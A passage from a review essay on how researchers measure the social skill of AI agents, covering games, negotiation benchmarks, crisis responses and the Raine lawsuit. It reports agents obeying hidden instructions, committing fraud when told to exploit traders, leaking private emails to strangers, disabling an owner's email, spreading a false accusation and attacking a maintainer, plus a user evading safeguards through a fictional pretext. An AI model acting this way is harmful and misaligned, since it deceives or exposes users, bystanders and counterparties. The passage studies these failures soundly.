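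The annotators also had to explain their votes. Six of the ten most common themes in their comments concerned what the character did, such as whether it calmed a conflict or settled a matter, and most of these comments were negative. Wang and colleagues conclude that models understand social situations better than they act in them. The count alone is weak evidence for this, since a clumsy remark is easier to spot than a mistaken inference, and a single reply is too short to settle anything. But the results from the pictures, the clothes shop, and the branching stories of Chen and colleagues also support this conclusion.

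### Ratings from games

Role-plays need someone to judge how well the conversation went, but in a game the rules determine who did better. Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein (2026), in *Communicate-Predict-Act*, had eight models play 928 matches across five games, in groups of two to five. In each round, the players exchange messages in pairs, then each privately predicts what the others will do, and then they all act at once.

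| Game | What the players do | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition | Form a group and agree on how to share the gains | Building groups and dividing resources |
| Scheduler | Settle on one option although their preferences differ; failing to agree is worst for all | Compromise |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Draw on a shared resource that lasts only if they hold back | Self-restraint and free-riding |
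| Survivor | Use limited ammunition to be the last one standing | Alliances and betrayal |
| HUPI | Try to pick the highest whole number that nobody else picks | Reasoning about others' reasoning |

A player who ruins cooperation lowers everyone's score, so comparing only players in the same match would hide the harm it does. Shoresh and colleagues therefore also compared models that had taken the same place in separate matches against identical opponents. They turned all these comparisons into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. The difference between two ratings gives the probability that model A does better than model B:

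P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

GPT-5 had the highest overall rating, 1603, and Mistral Small 24B had the lowest, 1420. The exponent is (1420 − 1603) / 400, or about −0.46. Ten to that power is about 0.35, and 1 divided by 1.35 is 0.74, so GPT-5 should do better about 74 per cent of the time. Mistral beat GPT-5 in about a quarter of their comparisons. This close fit is expected because the ratings come from the same matches.

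Shoresh and colleagues also ran the games without messages, and the differences between models became much smaller. This is good evidence that the ratings depend on how models deal with others in conversation, and not only on how well they calculate the best move.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a single overall rating for each model predicts which model wins a comparison. Suppose we pick at random one comparison that a model won and one that it lost. The AUC is the probability that the prediction gave the model a better chance in the one it won. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The overall ratings reached 0.67, and adding separate adjustments for each game raised this only to 0.69. Models that do well in one game tend to do well in others, but the tendency is modest. For example, GPT-5 came first in four games but fourth in Scheduler, the game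 about compromise.

Seven measures of how the models behaved predicted match results better than ratings did. They included how accurately a player predicted others' actions (the measure of theory of mind), how predictable the player itself was, how much its messages influenced others, and how well it planned and learned. Together, the measures reached an AUC of 0.75 with the same weights for every game and 0.82 with different weights for each. Ratings reached 0.67, but the figures are not directly comparable because the seven measures come from the same match whose result they predict. They can help explain a win afterwards but could not have been used to forecast it, so a buyer who wants to know how an agent will do next month has only the ratings to go on.

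Influence and predictability mattered most for success, and planning and theory of mind mattered least. Shoresh and colleagues suggest that talking, shaping events and adapting may help more than overthinking the situation. Two other explanations are possible. First, their measure of influence is close to a measure of success itself, because a player whose messages persuade the others to catch fewer fish has done most of what the game requires. Second, theory of mind may help players succeed by making them more influential, since it is easier to persuade others when one knows what they want. A statistical model that includes both would then attribute theory of mind's effect to influence.

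### Ratings by the people who deal with an agent

Researchers can also ask users to rate an interaction. The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire, which more than a hundred researchers helped to develop, covers 19 aspects of an interaction, including the agent's likeability, attentiveness and coherence and the user's trust in it. The full version has 90 items and the short one has 24. Such ratings deserve some weight if Spitzberg is right that the other people present are the best judges of appropriateness. In a 2026 survey, 89 per cent of respondents said they had met an agent they perceived as socially intelligent. A respondent could say yes after one impressive conversation, so the figure shows how common the impression is but not how most agents behave.

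An agent can make a good impression through its style alone. In SOTOPIA, GPT-4 always restated what the other player had said before answering, a technique taught as active listening. It used 45.5 words per turn, compared with 16.8 for people. It scored as high as people on believability but was worse at reaching its goals. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in their annotators' comments, which were fairly balanced between praise and criticism on how well models stayed in character but overwhelmingly negative on their reasoning and conduct. They warn that tests based on convincing role-play may overestimate social intelligence.

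An effective agent may also make a poor impression. In ALIVE-World's second scenario, four participants discuss a problem without a leader and try to agree. The other three liked GPT-5 least of the 12 models tested, rating it 5.0 out of 10 on average. Yet the group adopted about 72 per cent of what it had first proposed, the second-best result. If real colleagues reacted the same way, a questionnaire would rank GPT-5 last, while a count of adopted proposals would rank it near the top. Both results would be accurate, so an employer would want to see both.

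Ratings also miss harm to people who were deceived, like the grieving colleague, and to people who are never asked for a rating. The customers who left the shop while the assistant stood at the fitting room would probably never receive a questionnaire. To find such failures, researchers need a record of what the agent did and someone to judge it.

### Can a language model judge social conduct?

Human judges are expensive; Wang and colleagues spent $132,400 on theirs. To check whether GPT-4 could replace human judges, Zhou and colleagues had both score the same 200 SOTOPIA conversations. When the players were models, GPT-4's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.71 on goal completion, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. The correlation was 0.56 for relationships, 0.33 for social rules and 0.22 for secrets. GPT-4 was thus fairly good at judging whether an agent achieved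 its goal, but poor at judging whether it followed social rules and kept secrets. It also tended to be more lenient than people, especially on those last two measures.

The figures may be low partly because models rarely broke rules badly enough to lose points. When nearly all scores are the same, even a good judge's scores will correlate weakly with anyone else's. But rare, serious breaches are what a firm most needs to find before it releases an agent, and these data don't show that a model judge would catch them.

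Newer AI judges still often disagree with human experts. In a separate check, Wang and colleagues had three experts agree on labels for 152 pairs of replies. Individual human annotators matched the experts' labels 84 per cent of the time. Four recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched them 43 to 45 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from picking among the four labels at random. The annotators had trained for this task, which may explain part of the roughly 40-point gap but is unlikely to explain all of it.

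Xuan and colleagues report far better agreement, with correlations of about 0.80 between GPT-4o's and people's ratings of mutual understanding and remaining confusion. But their judge had an easier task, because the sample mixed ordinary conversations with ones in which a player had been deliberately confusing. A judge that can tell these apart will agree well with people, whereas Wang and colleagues' judges had to choose between two fluent replies from capable models. Model judges therefore seem good enough to find conversations that broke down and to check whether an agent reached its goal, but human judges are still necessary for finer questions of tact and propriety.

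Some researchers check one model judge against another, which is much weaker evidence. Shoresh and colleagues did this for their scores of influence, planning and learning, which run from 0 to 3. The two judges gave the same score 54 per cent of the time and came within one point of each other 81 per cent of the time. Two judges scoring at random would come within one point 62.5 per cent of the time. Two models can also make the same mistake. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their judges may share biases with the agents they evaluate. Three models vote on each result in their test, and two of them, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, are also among the seven models being tested.

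### Do simulated partners behave like people?

An agent's score also depends on its partner. In one SOTOPIA task, GPT-4 and Llama 2 had to find out whether they had a friend in common. GPT-4 asked, but Llama 2 kept failing to answer, and both failed the task. A stronger partner raises the score. *SOTOPIA-Ω* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that on a set of hard tasks, GPT-4 scored 6.66 for goal completion with a copy of itself and 5.92 with GPT-3.5.

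Scores from different papers are hard to compare when the partner and judge differ. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a goal score of 4.3 for Qwen3.5-4B, a small recent model, before further training. GPT-3.5 scored 6.45 in the original SOTOPIA experiments. This difference doesn't establish that the newer model has less social skill, because the two studies used different partners and judges.

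Xu and colleagues made the most careful attempt to check their simulated partners. Ten people watched clips from the simulation, imagined themselves as the customer or participant, and rated their attitude to the tested agent and their interest in what it offered. Their ratings correlated with the simulated partners' own records at 0.72 and 0.71. The human raters correlated with one another at 0.67, so their ratings agreed with the simulation's records about as well as with each other's. This is encouraging, but the raters were only imagining a purchase and spent no money.

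In a second, less reassuring check, Xu and colleagues used four different models to run the simulated partners and compared how the tested agents ranked under each. The rankings correlated at 0.72 in the shop and 0.68 in the group discussion. Strong agents therefore still tend to rank above weak ones when the partner model changes, but two agents with similar scores may well swap places. Replacing the simulated customers with real ones could change the rankings even more.

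Of these tests, only SOTOPIA had people talk with a model, in 40 conversations with a model from 2023. Nobody yet knows how well the newer role-plays and games predict success with human partners. A modest study could test this by having a few hundred people play the customer or the colleague and comparing the resulting model rankings with those from simulated partners.

### Scores that reward the goal whatever the means

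Shoresh and colleagues define social intelligence as the ability to achieve objectives among others who may be partners or rivals. Under this definition, a well-timed betrayal in Survivor raises a model's rating just as an honest agreement in Scheduler does, so the ratings measure effectiveness reasonably well but do not measure appropriateness. The researchers argue that honesty and cooperation often emerge anyway because they benefit players who meet repeatedly. This is true of many games, but an agent that cancels a subscription or sells a used car may never meet the other party again.

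SOTOPIA scores conduct separately from goal completion, but researchers often take a plain average of its seven dimensions, so three extra points for the goal cancel three points lost for breaking social rules. The guilt-laden message to the grieving colleague could then score the same as an honest one that achieved less, or higher if the judge missed the invented favours. Reporting the seven scores separately prevents a high goal score from hiding a low score for conduct.

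Goal scores can also be high when the conversation is poor. Zhang and colleagues found agents with perfect goal scores that kept repeating themselves or drifted off the subject after two rounds. They also trained several small models on dialogues that used strategies from negotiation theory. When each model talked with a copy of itself, the best small model had an average goal score of 8.91, compared with 8.60 for GPT-4. The small models may have become better negotiators, or they may have learned to produce the kind of dialogue that the judge scores highly. Testing them in conversations with people would help show which explanation is right.

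Training an agent to reach its goals can also improve its relationships, but the method with the best goal score may not have the best relationship score. Gong and colleagues trained their model to reach its goals in fewer words. Its goal score rose from 4.3 to 5.6, the best of the methods they compared, and its relationship score rose from -0.2 to 0.8. A rival method scored lower on goals (5.3) but higher on relationships (1.5), while producing about 55 per cent more text. A traveller rebooking a flight would probably prefer the brief agent, but someone who negotiates with the same supplier every month might prefer the one that is better at relationships.

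Some scores penalise restraint. In Wan and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 came last of the seven models at staying in role. The researchers read the transcripts and found that it often responded mildly where the role called for confrontation. Some roles also require deception, so a model that tends to be honest loses points. Both tendencies may be strengths in an assistant, even if they make it a worse actor.

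In ALIVE-World's simulated shop, an agent succeeds by making a sale. OpenAI's o3 aroused almost three times as much interest in buying among impulsive customers as Claude Opus 4.6 did, and this counts in its favour even if the customers later regret what they buy. If the simulation also recorded what each customer needs and can afford, researchers could tell an agent that helps customers from one that exploits their weaknesses.

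## What does a user lose when an agent represents them badly?

An agent that bargains badly costs its user money, often without the user finding out. Suppose an agent buys a used bicycle for $90 when the seller would have taken $60. The user never learns about the $60 and may well be pleased with the purchase. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Walmart already uses agents from a firm called Pactum to negotiate its smaller contracts with thousands of suppliers.

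### What a representative owes

In the bicycle purchase, the user is the principal and the seller is the counterparty. Lawyers, estate agents and financial advisers also deal with counterparties on a principal's behalf. People hire them because they know more or can do more, which also makes their work hard to check. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives this imbalance as the reason the law requires more of a representative than the contract states.

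The duty of loyalty requires a representative to put the principal's interests ahead of their own. The duty of care requires them to act "with the care, competence, and diligence normally exercised by agents in similar circumstances", according to the legal wording quoted in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025). The duty of confidentiality requires them to keep the principal's private information to themselves. Someone buying the bicycle for a friend should therefore take no commission from the seller, find out what similar bicycles cost, and not mention that the friend would pay $100.

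*Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains that the law requires loyalty because representatives might exploit their position. A language model has no financial interest of its own, although the company behind it does, and most of the failures researchers have measured so far don't involve this kind of exploitation. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, found that leading models often gave up their principal's position after little resistance, and they warn that a friendly model may also reveal private information without being asked. They attribute these failures to developers training assistants to be open, agreeable and keen to reach consensus, which suits a conversation with the user but gives a seller something to exploit.

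*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that an agent should be loyal to its principal except where this would break the law. The paper considers loyalty breached if a developer's own idea of harmlessness deprives the principal of a benefit. Appropriateness is a stricter limit because it also rules out some legal conduct, such as pressuring a grieving colleague into a meeting.

### Scoring a deal

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, published in May 2026, measures how well agents fulfil some of these duties. In its marketplace tasks, the agent buys one product for a user. The user has a maximum price, and the seller has a secret minimum. The seller always opens above the user's maximum, so the agent has to bargain. In the calendar tasks, the agent manages a user's calendar for one day and gets a meeting request from another person's agent. The first request always clashes with the user's calendar,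 but at least three other slots are free for both people. The agent knows how much the user likes each slot, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other person's preferences are the exact reverse.

Negotiation theorists call the range of deals that both sides could accept the zone of possible agreement. If the user would pay up to $100 for the bicycle and the seller would accept $60, the zone runs from $60 to $100. Outcome optimality is the share of this range that the agent wins for its principal:

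outcome optimality = (buyer's maximum − price) / (buyer's maximum − seller's minimum)

A price of $60 scores 1 and a price of $100 scores 0. At $90, the buyer's share is (100 − 90) / (100 − 60) = 0.25, and the seller gets the other 0.75. For meetings, the score uses how much the user likes each slot instead of the price. If the user values the three free slots at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 and the agent gets the one valued at 0.5, it scores (0.5 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3), or about 0.33. A test that only checked whether the agent had completed its task would count all these deals as equally successful.

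An agent can also get a good deal by luck, for instance if the seller suddenly drops the price. Microsoft therefore adds a score for due diligence, which is the share of the agent's decisions that match what a fixed procedure would have done at the same point. The procedure gathers the relevant information, opens with a position that favours the user, and concedes only when the better options have run out. Outcome optimality and due diligence together measure the duty of care.

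Microsoft's *Running benchmarks* documentation lists a separate score for confidentiality, called "privacy preservation". It also states that a language model judges each task and that, by default, this is the same model that plays the agents. That matters little for a price, which anyone can check, but more for judgements about whether an agent has revealed private information.

### Deals that close on poor terms

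Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, always against a counterparty run by Gemini 3 Flash. The agents almost always booked the meeting or closed the deal, but in the marketplace all four models scored at or near zero for outcome optimality. For the bicycle, such a score would mean paying close to $100. The models did better at scheduling meetings but still averaged below 0.5.

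Microsoft sorts the results into four types, with 0.5 as the dividing line on both scores.

| Type | Outcome | Diligence | With the bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Good | Good | Checks prices, opens low and pays $70 |
| Lucky | Good | Poor | Checks nothing, but the seller drops to $70 |
| Ineffective | Poor | Good | Checks prices, opens low and still pays $95 |
| Negligent | Poor | Poor | Checks nothing and pays $98 |

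GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95 per cent of marketplace tasks. The three newer models were ineffective in about 90 per cent, meaning they followed the recommended procedure but gained almost nothing. Microsoft attributes this to a lack of ability rather than a lack of care. Another possible explanation is that the procedure leaves out something that matters in bargaining, such as a credible threat to walk away.

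Every model was robust in more than half of the calendar tasks, with GPT-4.1 at 63 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash at 90 per cent. But if Gemini's average score in the same runs was below 0.5, its robust results must have averaged less than 0.56, so most of them only just counted as good. In one failure, GPT-4.1 proposed the user's favourite slot and then gave way early. In another, it accepted the first proposal without checking the calendar and double-booked the user.

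Better instructions helped somewhat. When Microsoft told the agents to consult every available source and push for the best outcome, GPT-5.4 gained the most, 0.21 in calendar tasks and 0.12 in the marketplace, which is worth $4.80 on the bicycle. GPT-4.1, which most needed the advice, barely improved.

Manipulative counterparties made things worse. Some followed prepared strategies for applying pressure or extracting information, and others used odd tactics that a model had invented. Microsoft reports that agents gave way to appeals to authority, claims that everyone else had agreed, fear of missing out and instructions hidden in messages. In calendar tasks, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused manipulative requests with any regularity, and the other three models ended up with much worse meeting times. Marketplace scores had almost no room to fall, so the fact that they hardly changed doesn't show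 that the agents resisted.

### How much depends on the set-up

The marketplace scores look less alarming beside later results. Hua and colleagues, who also work at Microsoft, used an adapted version of the same marketplace with different opponents, where GPT-4.1 scored 0.804 and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 0.985. GPT-4.1 paid nearly the maximum in the original version but won four-fifths of the range in the adapted one, so a single number can't express its bargaining skill. The first result still shows that a capable model can fail badly, but anyone buying an agent would need to test it against the kind of counterparty it will meet.

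Hua and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to bargain. Its marketplace score rose from 0.174 to 0.838. As a buyer, it opened below its target price in 3 per cent of negotiations before training and 78 per cent afterwards. In SOTOPIA, GPT-4 had the same weakness as the untrained model. The improvement supports the view that the poor results come from how developers train assistants rather than from model size.

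However, the training did not make the model better at negotiation in general. Training in the marketplace helped it with another price negotiation but not with calendar scheduling, and training on calendar scheduling roughly halved its score in that price negotiation, from 0.318 to 0.167. A firm therefore cannot assume that an agent that schedules well will also negotiate prices well.

None of these scores compares agents with people on the same tasks, and people miss possible gains too. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups of people traded coloured chips that each player valued differently. They scored 0.537 on a scaled measure of their joint gains, well short of the best possible, partly because they preferred one-for-one swaps, which seemed fair. An agent that falls short of the ideal might still do better than the user would have done alone.

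### Taking the first offer

An agent can also lose its user money by choosing the wrong seller. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which agents ordered meals or hired contractors for customers, while other agents represented the businesses. One customer wanted crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other order was worth nothing. The customer's gain was this value minus the price paid. If flautas cost $11 on average, the customer would gain $12 by paying $10 at a suitable restaurant, but lose $8 by paying $8 at one without live music.

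When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves. Lengthening the list of results from three to 100 lowered the customers' total gain by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

Every model strongly favoured the business that answered first. Agents accepted the first proposal up to 93 per cent of the time, according to Microsoft's later summary, while the paper gives a range of 60 to 100 per cent, depending on the model and market. This doesn't hurt the user if the offers are equally good. But an agent that contacts many unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a poor offer first, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that this is partly why longer lists led to worse results.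 Favouring the first offer would also give businesses a reason to invest in fast replies instead of lower prices.

Some businesses in the experiment also lied in their descriptions. One restaurant claimed awards it had never won, and another warned of food poisoning at its rivals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this manipulation. Hidden instructions to choose a particular business often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to that business.

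### When one side has the better agent

If both sides use agents, the person with the weaker one may get a worse deal. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that in simulated consumer deals, users of weaker agents lost significant amounts to users of stronger ones. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports that some agents also ignored their user's budget or failed to agree on a deal that would have suited both sides.

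Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tried this with real people and belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each agent had $100 to spend, and the agents negotiated for a week without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. One all-Opus version was binding. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to swap the goods.

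Opus did better on most measures. In the mixed versions, people represented by Opus closed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic notes that part of the price gap could come from Opus finding better opportunities rather than bargaining harder, because deals weren't assigned at random.

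The people with the weaker agent hardly noticed the difference. Participants rated the fairness of deals by Opus at 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku at 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance.

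Anthropic concludes that people who lose out through weaker agents might not realise it, but the survey doesn't quite prove this. Participants saw their results from all four versions when they ranked them, though they didn't know which model had produced each. Some may have noticed that they got less money but cared more about which things they ended up with. In an ordinary market, though, a user sees only the deal their own agent made and has nothing to compare it with.

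Instructions made little difference here too. People who told their agents to bargain aggressively were no more likely to sell and did not pay less. Their items sold for about $6 more, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. A user therefore probably can't make up for a weak agent by telling it to bargain aggressively.

Switching to a stronger model may not fully solve the problem either. Tennenholtz and Madmon, in *Artificial Social Intelligence*, describe a large set of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games in which no model did best against every opponent. They therefore treat the choice of a model as a strategic decision that each side makes before the negotiation begins. Large firms can test several models against their usual suppliers, but a person selling a bicycle will rarely do so.

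### What a good outcome score leaves out

Outcome optimality assumes that the agent knows exactly what its user wants. Microsoft's agents received the user's preferences as numbers, but Anthropic's learned them only from an interview of less than ten minutes. One of Anthropic's agents bought its user the same snowboard he already owned, a mistake that better bargaining would not have prevented.

The score also doesn't measure how the agent got its result. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market in which 100 agents traded for their users, and then had five models take over 20 of the agents for a week. Under ordinary instructions, the agents earned $20 each on average. When the researchers told them to exploit other traders, they earned $33, and most of the increase came from selling items they had never had. Judged by earnings alone, they had become better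 representatives. But their users would probably lose some of this money through refunds and bad ratings, and few would want to be held responsible for the fraud.

All five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer, even under ordinary instructions, and did so more often when they had sales targets and deadlines. Some of these cases may be poor bookkeeping rather than deceit, because the simulated platform did not reserve an item once a seller had accepted an offer. A user whose name is on the account would suffer much the same damage to their reputation in either case.

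Most of Microsoft's tasks are also zero-sum, whereas real negotiations often cover several issues, which lets both sides gain. For example, a worker who cares most about location and a recruiter who cares most about salary can both do well if each gives way on the other's priority. Hua and colleagues included a job negotiation of this kind and measured each result against the agreement that is best for whichever side does worse. But their reward still rises when an agent gets more for its side than that agreement would give. Meetings with several people raise further problems, because an agent may have to give up a slot that suits its user to find one that everyone can attend.

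The most serious omission is the effect of one negotiation on later ones. Microsoft acknowledges that its scores treat every counterparty alike and every task as a single encounter, although pushing too hard for a meeting slot with a senior executive may damage a valuable relationship. Suppose the bicycle seller is a shop from which the user wants to buy one bicycle now and another next year. A price of $80 each time leaves the user $20 better off per purchase, or $40 in total. An agent that forces the first price down to $65 gains the user $35, but if the shop then refuses to deal with it again, the user ends up $5 worse off than if they had paid $80 twice. Outcome optimality would still score the $65 deal at 0.875 and each $80 deal at 0.5.

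The friendlier bargain would score better on another measure. Tennenholtz and Madmon describe fairness in terms of how close the price is to the midpoint of what the two sides would accept, so $80 is the fairest price and $60 is as unfair as $100. Neither measure is right for every user. One participant in Project Deal told Claude it was important that coworkers see them as nice and not as a haggler. If that person's agent accepted a low price from a colleague, it may have done what they wanted.

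## What harm do agents do when they misread people or social rules?

An agent that misreads people can leave someone in danger without help, reveal their private affairs or damage their reputation. Some of those people never chose to deal with the agent, whereas bad bargaining mostly costs the agent's own user money.

An agent can go wrong at four steps. Suppose the grieving colleague answers the request for a new date with "I'll manage". The agent may not notice how short her reply is. It may notice but take the reply as a yes. It may understand that she is struggling but not know the norm that people leave mourners alone in the week of a funeral. Or it may know the norm and book the meeting anyway, because its instructions require a date this week. Training the agent to recognise feelings would help it notice and interpret her reply, but would not change what it does when its instructions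 conflict with a norm it already knows.

### Noticing that something has gone wrong

Researchers can use video to study the social cues that robots miss. In *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset*, Lee, Kim and colleagues collected 403 recordings of people talking with Jibo, a small tabletop robot that speaks and turns towards people. In some recordings, Jibo exchanged personal stories with people, and in others it coached them in positive psychology at home or in student dormitories. Three trained research assistants marked the moments when Jibo handled the conversation well or badly, and 43 per cent of their labels marked errors by the robot, such as answering too late or forgetting the user's name.

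Lee and colleagues then asked 18 AI models to judge the same moments.

| Question | Best model | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the robot make a social error? | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Was this an error, good conduct or neither? | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Why was this an error? (five options) | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| What should the robot have done? (five options) | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.20 |

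The best models were hardly better than chance at detecting a social error. When told that a moment contained one, they could explain and correct it almost as well as people, although GPT-4o needed some worked examples first. Detection was therefore the main weakness, but the test may explain part of it, because the models saw at most a few still images or about one frame per second, which hides short pauses and glances. The newest model tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, and later models may do better. Still, a firm that plans to have one model monitor another for social errors should first check that the first model can detect them.

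### Distress in conversation with a chatbot

Missed cues matter most when the user is thinking about suicide. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, around 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some users belong to both groups.

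OpenAI warns that these estimates may change considerably, because rare events are hard to count. Suppose a detector correctly flags 90 per cent of the 1,500 people at risk and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would flag 1,350 people who are at risk and about 1,000 who are not. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people at risk.

In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. It tested the new model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An automated grader rated 91 per cent of the new model's responses as meeting OpenAI's guidelines, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version. Clinicians also found 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. OpenAI chose these conversations because models tend to fail on them, so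 the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower.

However, OpenAI wrote the guidelines, built the tests and reported the results itself. The clinicians who rated responses on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. The 91 per cent therefore shows that the model follows OpenAI's guidelines closely, but it is less clear how many of its responses a given psychiatrist would endorse.

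Long conversations are a particular worry because someone in crisis may write to a chatbot for weeks. If each reply had an independent 1 per cent chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in a hundred would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Failures are probably not independent, because a conversation that has produced one bad reply is likely to produce more. Fewer people would then be affected, but more severely. OpenAI built a separate set of long conversations that were likely to go wrong and estimates that its latest models stayed over 95 per cent reliable in them.

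OpenAI also began passing some conversations in which its software detects distress to slower reasoning models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The company considers these models more consistent in applying safety guidelines, but the change can only help people whose distress the software detects.

### The Raine lawsuit

An agent that notices distress can still do harm if it responds wrongly, and a lawsuit against OpenAI is largely about this problem. Both sides agree that Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, later talked to it about suicide, and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued that August.

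The family claims that ChatGPT encouraged Raine, helped him with the method and urged him to hide something he had wanted his relatives to find. In *Objection*, Orlins, a public defender who sides with the family, gives figures from their complaint. The family alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Raine did. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, and that the conversations still continued.

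OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company's November 2025 reply blamed his improper use of the product and his breach of its terms. OpenAI argues that the complaint quotes his chats selectively. It says Raine told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at age 11 and that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. According to Orlins, the company also argued that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times and that he got around its safeguards by claiming he was building a character for a story. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT as it was programmed to work.

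The chat logs in OpenAI's filing are sealed, so outsiders cannot check either account, and neither side's filing establishes what caused the death. But if both sides' counts are right, the software detected Raine's distress many times, and the question is whether it responded adequately. A test that scores one reply at a time might pass all hundred referrals. Someone who had followed the conversation for months would probably have realised long before the hundredth that referrals were not working. Anyone who remembered Raine's earlier messages would also have found the story about a character less convincing, if he told it.

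A more recent lawsuit concerns events after OpenAI's October 2025 update. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that the parents claim that 23 days before their son died in April 2026, he asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and that nobody alerted them. A single allegation cannot show how often the updated model fails. Better conversational skill also could not fix the alleged failure to alert the parents, because a chatbot can respond well to a teenager and still have no way to reach a parent. OpenAI had announced in September 2025 that it was working on letting users add trusted contacts.

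### Whom agents obeyed and what they disclosed

An agent that can send emails and change files can also harm people who never talk to it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied six agents, each with an owner, an email account, a lasting memory, access to chat servers and control of a computer. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model for two of them and Kimi K2.5 for the other four. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

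The agents obeyed almost anyone whose request did not look harmful, even if the request did nothing for the owner. When a researcher said he was short of time, one agent gave him a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number in an email, but when a researcher asked for the whole email, it sent the number along with bank and medical details. It apparently treated the number as private but did not detect that the email contained it.

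Agents also misread people's reactions. One agent named six researchers in a public post without asking them, and one of the researchers complained. The agent apologised and reasonably offered to remove his name, but he rejected this and each later offer as insufficient. The agent then deleted information from its memory, showed him internal files, promised to leave the server and stopped answering people uninvolved in the dispute. It treated his continued anger as proof that it had not done enough. Shapira and colleagues suspect that training models to respond helpfully to distress made this possible. If so, making an agent more responsive to users in crisis could also make it easier to exploit with feigned distress.

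In another case, an agent seems to have had no settled norm for handling a request. A researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file on their owner's system. Doug refused and Mira complied. When Doug criticised this, Mira asked their owner how strict it should be with such requests, then said it would refuse them in future. Shapira and colleagues found no record of the new policy in Mira's memory files, so it may not have lasted beyond that conversation.

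Owners and bystanders bore much of the damage. One agent disabled its owner's email set-up to protect a secret that a researcher had told it, but the email containing the secret stayed on the provider's server. It later removed people from a chat server because they were on a ban list that an outsider had planted, and it sent everyone on its mailing list a made-up accusation against a named person.

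This evidence shows that such failures occur, but not how often. Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses and did not try to estimate rates. They also gave outsiders direct access to the agents, against OpenClaw's security advice. The agents resisted many other attempts, for instance by refusing to forge a sender's address or alter stored emails.

### The attack on a maintainer

The best-known case outside a laboratory also dates from February 2026. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him personally. Several independent sources confirm this much. Willison (2026) describes the rejected change and the agent's public reply, which linked to the post and accused Shambaugh of prejudice. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer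 rejected an AI agent's code change request* reports that the task was open only to human contributors, and the AI Incident Database lists a report by The Register.

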